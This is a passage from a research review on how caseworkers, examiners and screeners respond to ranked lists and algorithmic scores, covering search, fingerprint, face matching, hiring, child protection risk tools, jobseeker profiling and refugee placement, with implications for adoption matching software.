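*In Google we trust*, an earlier paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, gives more weight to trust as an explanation. The researchers tracked the eyes of American college students during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. The students strongly favoured links in higher positions even when their summaries were less relevant. Those who got a worse order examined the page more closely but did less well on the tasks.

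Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 German students in 2016 (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*), and only part of the result held. Position still had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance now determined what they clicked. After the task, each student rated every result from 0 to 100, in random order, so the researchers could compare the clicks with the students' own judgement. With only about eight people in each group, the study provides little information about the size of either effect, but it suggests that people can read a list from the top and still choose well.

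Students who saw the results in reverse order spent 37.6 seconds looking at them, compared with 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal order. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, likewise found that people searched longer when the best result was low on the page, and that they succeeded less often.

A caseworker who skims family profiles before requesting a full home study is doing something similar to these students, except that investigating the wrong family can waste weeks, while a wrong click wastes a few seconds. The higher stakes give her more reason to read carefully, but the time each investigation takes also gives her more reason to stop at the first acceptable family. We therefore can't tell from the comparison with web search whether the order of the list would affect her more or less than it affected the students.

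### Experts at their own work

Like caseworkers, fingerprint examiners make consequential decisions for a living. An automated fingerprint identification system compares a print from a crime scene with a large database and returns a ranked list of candidates. An examiner then compares the candidates by eye and decides whether any match.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, inserted thousands of altered lists of possible fingerprint matches into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom, or at the bottom. Its position affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. When examiners wrongly declared a match, the print they chose was more likely to be near the top, and they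 made such errors even when the true match was further down the same list.

This is stronger evidence than the search experiments because the participants were professionals doing their own jobs. It also suggests that position affects judgment as well as attention. An examiner who wrongly matches the top print has looked at it and misjudged it, so a high rank seems to make people more willing to accept an item.

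The link with quick comparisons could matter more for a caseworker who needs a foster bed by evening than for an adoption worker who has several weeks. However, examiners in ordinary casework largely set their own pace, so a quick comparison may mean that the print looked easy, in which case haste wasn't the cause.

Accurate software can make the habit worse. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that if 95% of true matches appear in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. This saves time and does no harm in most searches, but in the other 5% it removes the check the examiner was there to provide. The Dutch police, whose system the article describes, are considering whether to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates.

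A caseworker doesn't know how often the top family on her list is the right one, whereas a fingerprint examiner can learn roughly how often the top print is the right one.

### What a score adds to a place

The fingerprint lists also included similarity scores. Dror and Wertheim found that the scores of the matching prints did not affect the examiners, even though the prints' positions in the list did.

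An experiment with faces suggests the opposite, at least for how people perceive the options. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people recruited online to compare a robber's face from a surveillance camera with three candidates. Each candidate had a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, supposedly from face recognition software. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, and all three men were presumably innocent.

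Participants rated each candidate's similarity on a scale from 1 to 7. The candidate with a score of 98 averaged 4.21, the one with 90 averaged 3.58 and the one with 84 averaged 3.20. But the scores had no effect on whom participants finally named as the robber. Of the 110 who named someone, 34.5% chose the man with the highest score, 31.8% the man in the middle and 33.6% the man with the lowest.

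The man with the score of 98 always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of position. It was also a mild test, because with three faces on one page, nobody could overlook the bottom of the list. Most participants also did badly on an attention check. Still, the finding that ratings shifted while choices didn't is relevant to adoption, because Florida's matching teams have to rate possible families against the child's needs on a written scale. If a match score inflates those ratings, it can influence the committee that reads them, even if the rater would have picked the same family anyway.

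Biographical details may influence people more than numerical scores do. In a parallel task, the same participants were told that one of three candidates had previous convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery and one had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers again matched facts to faces at random. Among participants who named a culprit, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions. Stewart and Kukucka caution that this task showed the faces of Black men and the scoring task those of White men, so race may account for some of the difference between the results.

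A home study is full of such remarks. The experiment can't show that caseworkers should ignore them, because a family's history is legitimate evidence in adoption, whereas a man's record is not evidence of whether his face matches a photograph. But the experiment raises the possibility that a vivid sentence in the file will outweigh the score, which could make the decision better or worse.

Advice can also affect people who have the evidence in front of them. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces already labelled on screen, with labels such as "same" or "different". Most labels were right, but some were deliberately wrong. In all three experiments, people judged the wrongly labelled pairs less accurately.

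Such advice seems to influence people more when the evidence is weaker. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, reviewers made more mistakes when masks hid part of the face, and the software's decision influenced them more, but their confidence did not fall. The researchers concluded that reviewers may not notice how much they rely on the software rather than their own eyes. Old or incomplete home studies could put caseworkers in the same position, because gaps in a family's file make the score less trustworthy and also leave the caseworker with less information to contradict it.

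### When practice doesn't help

The face recognition research gives limited support to the idea that reading lists every week makes a caseworker good at spotting the software's mistakes.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of eight faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Participants had to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which face was theirs. The applicant appeared in half the lists. In 18 seconds per list, untrained people got 47.6% right. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work got 48.1%, which is not meaningfully better, and longer-serving officers did no better than newer ones.

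Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. They missed the right face as often as everyone else, but they were less likely to pick a wrong face when the right one was there. White and colleagues can't say whether training, feedback or natural talent explains their better score. Feedback is a plausible explanation, since other studies have found that people match faces better once they learn which of their answers were right.

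The researchers randomised the positions of the faces, so the results don't show the effect of order, but they are relevant to the acceptance half of the examination model. Software that searches a huge database fills the list with lookalikes, which makes a person's choice harder. Matching software may do the same with families. Once it has found ten households that all accept a nine-year-old with a physical disability, the remaining differences are largely ones it didn't measure, such as how patiently the parents talk about difficult behaviour. Unlike a passport officer with eight photographs, a caseworker can learn about these differences through interviews and home visits, but she gets no feedback about the families she turned down.

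People also err by overruling software when it is right. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching with simulated software, cites earlier work by the same researchers in which people helped by software did worse than the software alone. They overturned many of its correct decisions and failed to catch its errors. In the new experiment, people who trusted automation more benefited more from the software's help.

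That result depends on how good the software is. Modern face recognition is often more than 99.9% accurate at deciding whether two photographs show the same person, so a person who overrules it is usually wrong. Nobody has shown comparable accuracy for match scores, so an agency can't tell from the number of overrides whether a caseworker is discarding good advice or correcting bad advice.

### Choosing between several good candidates

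Hiring is the closest of these tasks to choosing a family, because several applicants may be suitable and there is no known right answer. In 2025, Wilson, Sim and colleagues ran a hiring experiment with 528 people in the United States, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants had similar qualifications; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention.

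The researchers discarded rounds in which someone chose the unqualified applicant, so every remaining choice contained two people from one racial group and one from the other. They counted how often two of the three people chosen were White. For high-status jobs, this happened 49.3% of the time without advice and 48.8% of the time with advice that recommended one applicant from each group.

Simulated AI recommendations then shifted participants' choices in the direction the researchers had set. When the AI recommended both White applicants and neither of the others, participants chose a White majority 90.4% of the time. When it recommended only the non-White applicants, they did so 9.3% of the time. With a milder bias, modelled on the behaviour of real language models, the AI favoured White applicants about 74% of the time and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

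The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. These participants were still 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White applicants. So if caseworkers say in a survey that they don't think much of the match score, their agency has learned little about how the score affects their decisions.

A more charitable reading of these results is that participants with no preference used the recommendation to break a tie, which was reasonable because the four serious applicants were about equally good. This isn't deference by the strict definition, because these participants would not have rejected the advice on their own judgement. Wilson and colleagues never had the AI recommend the unqualified applicant, so they can't say how many people would have followed it to a clearly worse choice.

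Participants who treated the two groups equally without the software reproduced its racial preference almost exactly when they used it. That pattern was indefensible even if each decision could be defended. Something similar could happen in adoption when caseworkers choose among several acceptable families. The Pennsylvania score gives 100 points for a compatible racial preference. Caseworkers who use such a score only to break ties will rarely pick a bad family, but they will keep passing over the same kinds of good families.

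The experiment's format also resembles adoption practice, since choosing three of five applicants is much like drawing up Oregon's shortlist of up to three families. However, the AI marked applicants as recommended or not, without ranking them. Participants could see all five CVs, so the results reflect the effect of a recommendation but not any further effect of a long list that hides its lower entries. The participants were also members of the public with four minutes and nothing at stake, whereas a caseworker will meet the family, answer to a supervisor and possibly learn of it if the placement breaks down.

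### When the software learns from the choices

Position effects can get into the data that developers use to improve a ranking. Keane and colleagues pointed out that if a search engine treats clicks as a sign of quality, a page that happens to start at the top will attract clicks because of its position, and those clicks will then keep it at the top.

Matching software would have the same problem if its developers treated caseworkers' choices as evidence of fit. Suppose two families are equally suitable, and caseworkers accept each one 30% of the time after reading its file. If caseworkers always open the first file on the list but open the second only 70% of the time, then over 100 searches they will choose the first family 30 times and the second 21 times. A program trained on these choices would rate the first family about 40% more suitable and place it first again.

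Dividing the number of times caseworkers chose a family by the number of times they opened its file removes the error, because 30 out of 100 and 21 out of 70 are both 30%. This requires the software to record which files caseworkers open. It also assumes that they judge a file the same way wherever it appears in the list. The fingerprint examiners who wrongly matched prints near the top of the list give some reason to doubt that, and measuring the remaining error would require shuffling the list.

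## How child protection workers use algorithmic risk scores

When someone calls a child protection hotline about a child, a worker has to decide whether the agency should investigate the family. In some American counties, the worker also sees a score for the child's risk of entering foster care. The tools that produce these scores assess reports of maltreatment rather than rank families for a child, and most of the children they score will never need an adoptive family. Their use is still the best-studied case of child welfare staff working with algorithmic advice, because researchers have followed thousands of real decisions and, in a few counties, scores were shown for a randomly selected set of reports.

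Research on how child protection workers use risk scores is recent. Only one study in the 2020 review by Saxena and colleagues had asked child welfare workers about their concerns and needs. The tools have since spread. Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas among the places that use one.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

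Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most of the research covers. One statistical model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the agency didn't investigate. Another estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. Both used county records about the children and adults in the report, including their earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history, behavioural health and use of public assistance. A second version, from November 2018, dropped public assistance and added birth records.

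The tool converts each estimate into a whole number from 1 to 20 and shows staff only the highest number for any child in the report. If a girl scores 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and her brother scores 10 and 3, the screen shows 15. The tool labels scores of 15 and above "high risk". A foster care score of 18 or more marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the agency should investigate. A supervisor can still decide against investigating, but has to document the reasons.

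The call screener, who answers the hotline, assesses the report and recommends whether to investigate before running the tool. The supervisor then sees the recommendation and the score together and decides. The score can't affect reports that the law requires the agency to investigate, such as allegations of sexual abuse.

Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to an undated web page from its DHS, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The tool may come before a federal court in a lawsuit by a disabled couple who claim the county took their child because of their disabilities. A judge refused to dismiss the claim in spring 2026. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes such tools, reports that the couple's lawyers say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The suit names only people as defendants, and the allegation remains unproven. Families can't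 check what part the score played because the county doesn't tell them their scores, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Database queries returned zero for things that were in the records, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. The researchers calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice, compared them with the scores shown, and found that most of the errors were small.

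Staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% when it was not. The investigators' findings supported these decisions. Among the families they visited in this band, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

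Staff corrected less for scores that were too high. They investigated overscored families about as often as correctly scored families with the same displayed score, except in the top band, where they investigated overscored families less often. When the tool wrongly marked a report as a mandatory screen-in, the agency still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that mark.

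"A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop," by De-Arteaga and colleagues, makes a good case for keeping people in the process, but it doesn't establish that anybody noticed an error. A screener who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern of decisions, because the facts that raise the correct score would also have worried her when she read the file or heard the call.

Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the reports that it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But among these high-risk reports, the rate was roughly the same whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This makes it hard to attribute the rise to the displayed score. There may have been too few badly underscored reports to reveal a difference, or the tool's arrival may have made staff examine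 every family's history more closely. A later trial in Colorado gives some support to the second explanation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the wrong scores did little damage because staff could still open the original records, where the missing history was visible, and had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Neither condition is permanent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of call screeners, found that less experienced workers' decisions tracked the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had done the job without them. This doesn't prove that the newer workers deferred to the scores, but child welfare agencies lose staff quickly, and as experienced screeners leave, fewer people remain who have worked without the tool.

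### Racial gaps, and a dispute over the data

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every report that scored 15 or more, which it has never done. In their original analysis, this policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

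In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their dataset was unsuitable, partly because its identification numbers could cause one child to be counted as several. The county sent new data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran everything in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new data had 35,697 records from after the tool's launch, down from 51,750.

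| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held in the second analysis, but the result on accuracy reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for staff using it. In the second, the tool was right 48.4% of the time and staff 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data can't show which is more accurate. The measure of accuracy was also unreliable, because it counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and an investigation can change the chance of both.

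The paper's title credits workers with reducing the algorithm's disparities. The table also fits the explanation that staff kept deciding much as they had before, and that the tool alone would have produced larger disparities. The gap in staff decisions barely changed when the tool arrived. In the corrected data, the hypothetical rule would also have investigated about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%, so part of the difference in disparities could come from the number of investigations rather than from who chose them. However, Cheng and colleagues had tried other cut-offs in the original data, and the staff's decisions were less unequal than the tool's at all of them.

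Rittenhouse (2026) is more favorable to the tool, concluding that its introduction narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in both screening and removals from home. The two findings are compatible, because a score can help staff decide more evenly even if following it mechanically would produce larger disparities than staff do.

### What staff know and the software doesn't

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny. The staff thought aloud as they took calls, ran the tool and made decisions, in sessions of about three hours. They used everything they knew to assess each report as a whole, and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. They were not trying to predict foster care or another report, and Stapleton and colleagues compare grading them on those predictions to judging a player "at a game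 they are not actually playing".

These accounts are limited as explanations for the racial figures. The researchers showed staff the figures before asking them how they made their decisions fair, which encourages flattering answers. The figures also came from 2016 to 2018, and by 2021 the county was using the second version of the tool.

Recordings of ordinary meetings avoid the problem of hindsight. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. A similar tool scored children from 1 to 20, and the county randomly chose which teams could see the scores. Teams with access were told to discuss the report before looking at the score.

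In all the transcripts, a high score changed the decision only twice. "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," one worker said. In one of the two cases, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it persuaded itself to take some unexplained cuts more seriously. In the other, the child already had an open report, and a score of 20 prompted the team to alert the colleagues handling it.

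The workers were interested in very high and very low scores, but one called those in the middle "useless" because they didn't point to either decision. When a score contradicted a team's judgment, its members looked for reasons the software might be wrong. Many of these reasons were sound, because the tool used 460 facts about the family's past and none about the new allegation. It couldn't account for a child having just been hurt, a divorce having set off a parent's drinking, or the person making the report being an angry former spouse. Some of the reasons were guesses, and the teams tended to forget that the tool had no data on parents' criminal records.

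Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a team criticising a score that matched its own view. The software's limits must have affected those scores too, so the teams were citing these limits more to explain away disagreement than to judge how much any score was worth.

The teams knew researchers were recording them, and they were observed in only one county, soon after the tool was introduced. Several teams made a game of guessing the score, and the low count of changed decisions does not include any influence on people who leaned towards the score they expected before seeing it.

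### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest study in this field suggests that a score can make a difference even if it rarely changes a stated decision, as in the transcripts. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. For half the households, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal within two years. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

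The score summarised past records that workers could already look up, and contained nothing about the new allegation. It was still informative, as the model would rank a child who was later removed above one who wasn't 76% of the time. Workers didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could use it.

The researchers used hospital records to measure harm independently of the agency's judgement. Children in the score group had 21% fewer hospital visits involving an injury, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 in the comparison group. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index combining six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment. The index result is just statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046), and the injury result just misses that threshold (p = 0.068). The difference was clearest among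 the worst-affected children. Roughly 0.6% of the score group fell into the most harmed 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 1.5% of the comparison group, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or favouring those with high scores. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the scores, and a child with a score of 20 was no more likely to get a visit when the team could see the number. However, teams that could see the scores picked different families to investigate. In the score group, investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the comparison group, and the children whom the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards.

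Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support for this. When the score was available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words that separate past from present, such as "prior" and "new". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But notes leave out much of a conversation, and the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number would have had the same effect.

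The score changed the teams' decision by changing which facts they discussed, so neither deference nor agreement describes its influence well. An agency that measured this influence by the share of decisions matching the software, the figure that was the same in the two imaginary offices, would have seen no effect here.

Some of the trial's other findings are weaker than they appear in its summary. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, and this difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. An early draft also reported highly significant reductions in health gaps between social groups. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a mistake in how they had used their statistics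 software, and the corrected estimates are indistinguishable from no change.

The claim that workers with the score would do better than the score alone is also based on calculation, because the law prohibited testing an automatic rule. Even under assumptions that favour the algorithm, its estimated results for children's health were slightly worse than the teams', but the difference was well within the margin of error. The evidence against automation is stronger on fairness. Investigating the highest-scoring 30% would have sent investigators to many more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a matching benefit to the children.

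A newer trial found a similar benefit, but in this one decisions did change with the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. More of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, little changed for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The placements themselves may explain some of that fall, because a child who has left home is less likely to be the subject of a new report about the parents. The trial found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

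### Supervisors, rules and time pressure

Nobody knows why Northampton's supervisors followed high scores and the Colorado teams didn't. The tools, their users and the stage of the case all differed. One possible reason is that supervisors reviewing other people's cases have less first-hand information to weigh against a score than a team that has just heard the whole allegation read out.

Allegheny's rule about documenting reasons is the closest thing to a test of formal pressure. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, even with the rule in place, the agency declined to investigate about a third of the reports marked as mandatory on the screen. Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21% of children, using corrected scores and data that the county later questioned. These figures can't isolate the rule's effect, because every report subject to it also had a high score. Staff may also feel pressure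 in cases that no such rule covers. In Douglas County, where the score required no particular action, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score".

Overriding a default isn't always good for the child. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* compared children just above the threshold for an automatic investigation with children just below it, who should be almost identical otherwise. Those above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the following two months. A default can therefore help children near the threshold whom staff might have passed over, which is a reason to examine each override rather than assume it was good judgement.

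The evidence on how workload affects workers' use of risk scores is poor. *Routinized Deference* argues that workers short of time rely on the recommendation and check exceptions instead of analysing cases. It cites a fall of about 15% in the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment after counties adopted screening tools, and an increase of a week in the average length of an investigation. Yet Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found a fall of only around 1% in confirmed maltreatment among investigated children across 121 counties. Neither figure measures how workers used the scores. Confirmations could have fallen because screening was careless or because investigators applied a stricter standard.

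Teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes discussing each report. In the Colorado trial, the score helped most in the longest discussions, those of 15 minutes or more. This suggests that such tools don't help mainly by speeding up easy decisions. It doesn't establish that the extra time made the score useful, because hard cases take longer to discuss.

### Changing the answers to get the result

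Workers who can't overrule a program can sometimes change its inputs. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes this happening with Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), an assessment of children in care. Caseworkers rate the child's needs, and a program uses the ratings to calculate how much the agency will offer to pay the foster parents. If the foster parents think the payment is too low, caseworkers alter the ratings to raise it. One supervisor described the purpose as "generating the right rate so foster parents are happy", with little attention to the child's mental health.

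According to the paper, altering the ratings was the only way caseworkers could still exercise judgement. A false rating may be justified if it secures a foster home that would otherwise refuse the child. But unlike an override, an altered rating leaves no record of disagreement. The worker and the program appear to have agreed, so anyone who later counts overrides will miss these cases.

The false rating can also affect a later adoption search. Suppose a caseworker records serious behaviour problems that the nine-year-old boy does not have, so that his foster parents receive more money, and the adoption search then copies the rating. Family A has ruled out children with such problems. Under the Pennsylvania formula, with behaviour weighted at 100 points, its score drops from 100% to 67% and it moves down the list, even though it would have suited the boy.

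### From one report to a list of families

A call screener handles every report that comes in, whatever its score. This limited the harm from wrong scores in Allegheny, because the screener still had the caller's account and the family's records even when the score was 3. A caseworker using a ranked list may never open the file of a family whose score is too low, so she is least likely to catch the errors that Allegheny's staff handled best.

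The research is more encouraging about the families whose files a caseworker does open. Workers who had information the software lacked were usually willing to act on it, and a caseworker learns far more of this kind of information from a home study or an interview than a screener does from a telephone call. But Douglas County's teams looked for faults only in scores they disliked, which suggests that a caseworker who already favours the first family on her list is unlikely to check its ranking.

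Middling scores would probably have a different effect in a ranked list. Douglas County's workers disregarded an 8 or a 12 because those scores didn't help them decide whether to investigate. A ranked list always puts one family first, even when the best score is mediocre, and the caseworker has to choose a family to start with.

The Colorado benefit depended on a score that predicted harm and that workers understood. They knew it covered the past and that they had to assess the new allegation themselves. Match scores lack comparable evidence that they predict outcomes, and where the formula is secret, a caseworker also can't tell whether what she learns from a good interview is new or was already counted in the questionnaire.

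An agency could repeat the Allegheny analysis on its own lists if it saved them as caseworkers saw them. It could find many families like family C, which ranked low only because of an outdated answer, and check how often caseworkers had contacted them. The agency could then learn whether its staff treated these families like other low-scoring families or recognized that they belonged at the top of the list.

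## How caseworkers use recommendations for jobseekers and refugees

Staff at employment offices and refugee agencies also get recommendations from software. In employment services, the software usually puts a jobseeker in a category that affects how much help they get. In refugee resettlement, it proposes a place for a family to live, which is closer to adoption matching because there are many options.

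Staff vary widely in how closely they follow these systems' recommendations. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) found that Swiss officials followed 97% of recommendations about where refugees should live. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) tested a system that recommended training and other schemes for unemployed people, and found that caseworkers in Swiss employment offices largely ignored it.

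### Jobseekers in categories

From 2014 until 2019, Polish employment offices used a scoring system to sort every unemployed person into one of three categories after a computer-based interview. The category determined what help a person could apply for. According to Niklas, a researcher in law and technology, 2% of people fell into the first category, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* analyses the values built into the scoring system.

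Counsellors could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Observers suggested that counsellors had too little time to examine the result, feared trouble with their supervisors, or believed the computer was objective.

The override rate may understate the counsellors' influence, because they also supplied the answers that produced the score. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how counsellors asked open questions and then fitted each reply to a preset answer. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. If a man said that he had a bad back and no car, the counsellor had to decide which was the main obstacle, and could choose with the resulting category in mind. Caseworkers who altered foster children's needs ratings to raise payments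 also chose inputs for the result they would produce. The Polish ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire so that jobseekers couldn't tailor their replies, but this also kept jobseekers from correcting a wrong answer.

In Portugal, software estimates each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, which counsellors use when they assign support. In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) studied whether counsellors detached themselves from the decision or stayed attached to it. They concluded that combining a score with human judgement was more complicated in practice than its promise of equal treatment suggests.

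Counsellors may have good reason to keep relying on their own judgment. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared selection for counselling in Flanders by algorithm, by counsellors and by jobseekers themselves. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the people in the study, and counsellors appeared to have valuable information about jobseekers that the data lacked.

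The Swiss employment system that caseworkers ignored came closer to a ranked list. It predicted how each jobseeker would fare in each available scheme and suggested the scheme with the best predicted result. The researchers randomly chose half the caseworkers in the pilot offices to receive these predictions, but let them decide as they liked. Behncke and colleagues concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to follow such a system. Stronger incentives would make sense only if the system's suggestions were better than the caseworkers' own choices, and a trial in which hardly anyone followed the suggestions can't show whether they were.

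Austria's system shows that a formal power to override software reveals little about what happens in practice. The system used characteristics such as age, gender, education and health to sort jobseekers into high, medium and low chances of finding work, and each group received different support, according to the trade publication PPC Land. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* reports that the employment service released only two of the 96 statistical models it said it used. It also cites the mathematician Paola Lopez, who found that the cut-offs between categories were set for technical reasons rather than reasons of employment policy. Advisers who saw a "low" rating therefore couldn't easily tell whether the client had narrowly missed "medium", or whether the model had already counted an illness the client mentioned.

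OECD's *Austrian Job Agency's AI Algorithm Criticized for Discrimination and Lack of Transparency* (2022) records that Austria's data protection authority banned the system in 2020. According to Eurofound, a federal court ruled in September 2025 that the system was lawful because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override it. Polish counsellors had the same authority, and Austrian critics expected similar results in Austria, since counselling sessions usually last about 15 minutes and advisers would feel pressure to justify contradicting the computer.

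### How refugee placement software chooses a place

GeoMatch, the program in the Swiss refugee trial, and Annie MOORE, which the American resettlement agency HIAS has used since 2018, use records of earlier arrivals to predict how likely a refugee is to find work in each possible location. They then search for the set of placements whose predicted chances of work add up to the most, without exceeding the number of people each location can take.

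In Switzerland, GeoMatch used a separate statistical model for each of the 26 cantons, or regions. The models used only gender, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language. The Swiss register doesn't record education, occupation, work history or how well a refugee speaks the local language. For each family, the program averaged its predictions for the adults.

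Ahani, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*, give Annie's second stage as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the program chooses placements to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i \sum_\ell v_{i\ell}\, z_{i\ell} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\ell z_{i\ell} \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i s_i\, z_{i\ell} \le c_\ell$$

Here $v_{i\ell}$ is the model's prediction of how many people in family $i$ would find work in location $\ell$, and $z_{i\ell}$ is 1 if the family goes there and 0 otherwise. The first limit prevents the program from sending a family to two places. The second keeps the number of people sent to a location within its capacity $c_\ell$, where $s_i$ is the size of family $i$. The program can also rule out locations that lack something a family needs, such as support for single parents.

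The result may look wrong to someone who considers one case at a time. Suppose two refugees, each arriving alone, have these invented chances of finding work:

| | City X (one place left) | City Y (plenty of room) |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee 1 | 60% | 55% |
| Refugee 2 | 50% | 20% |

Refugee 1 is more likely to find a job in city X than in city Y, but the software assigns her to Y and gives the place in X to refugee 2. The expected number of jobs is then 1.05, compared with 0.80 if the two were swapped. An officer who swaps them raises refugee 1's chance of a job by 5 percentage points and lowers refugee 2's by 30.

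If refugee 2 won't arrive until next month, software that considers only this week's arrivals will give away the last place in X. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, corrected this in a later version, Annie 2.0, by putting a price on capacity. The program simulates future arrivals, estimates how much a place in each city is worth to them, and subtracts that price from the current family's score:

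$$\text{adjusted score} = u_{i\ell} - s_i\, p_\ell$$

The term $u_{i\ell}$ is again the expected number of jobs, and $p_\ell$ is the value, in expected jobs, of one place in location $\ell$. If the program expects refugee 2, the last place in X is worth 0.30 jobs to him. Refugee 1's adjusted score is then 0.30 in X and 0.55 in Y, so she goes to Y.

Adoption software does not lower a family's match score to account for other children who need that family, although families are scarce too. Suppose a family that is used to wheelchairs ranks first for a child without a disability. If that child's caseworker chooses the family, the nine-year-old boy who uses a wheelchair loses it. But a caseworker who gave up the best family for another child would be failing the child she acts for, so only someone responsible for all the children could reasonably adjust the scores this way.

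### Simulated gains and measured ones

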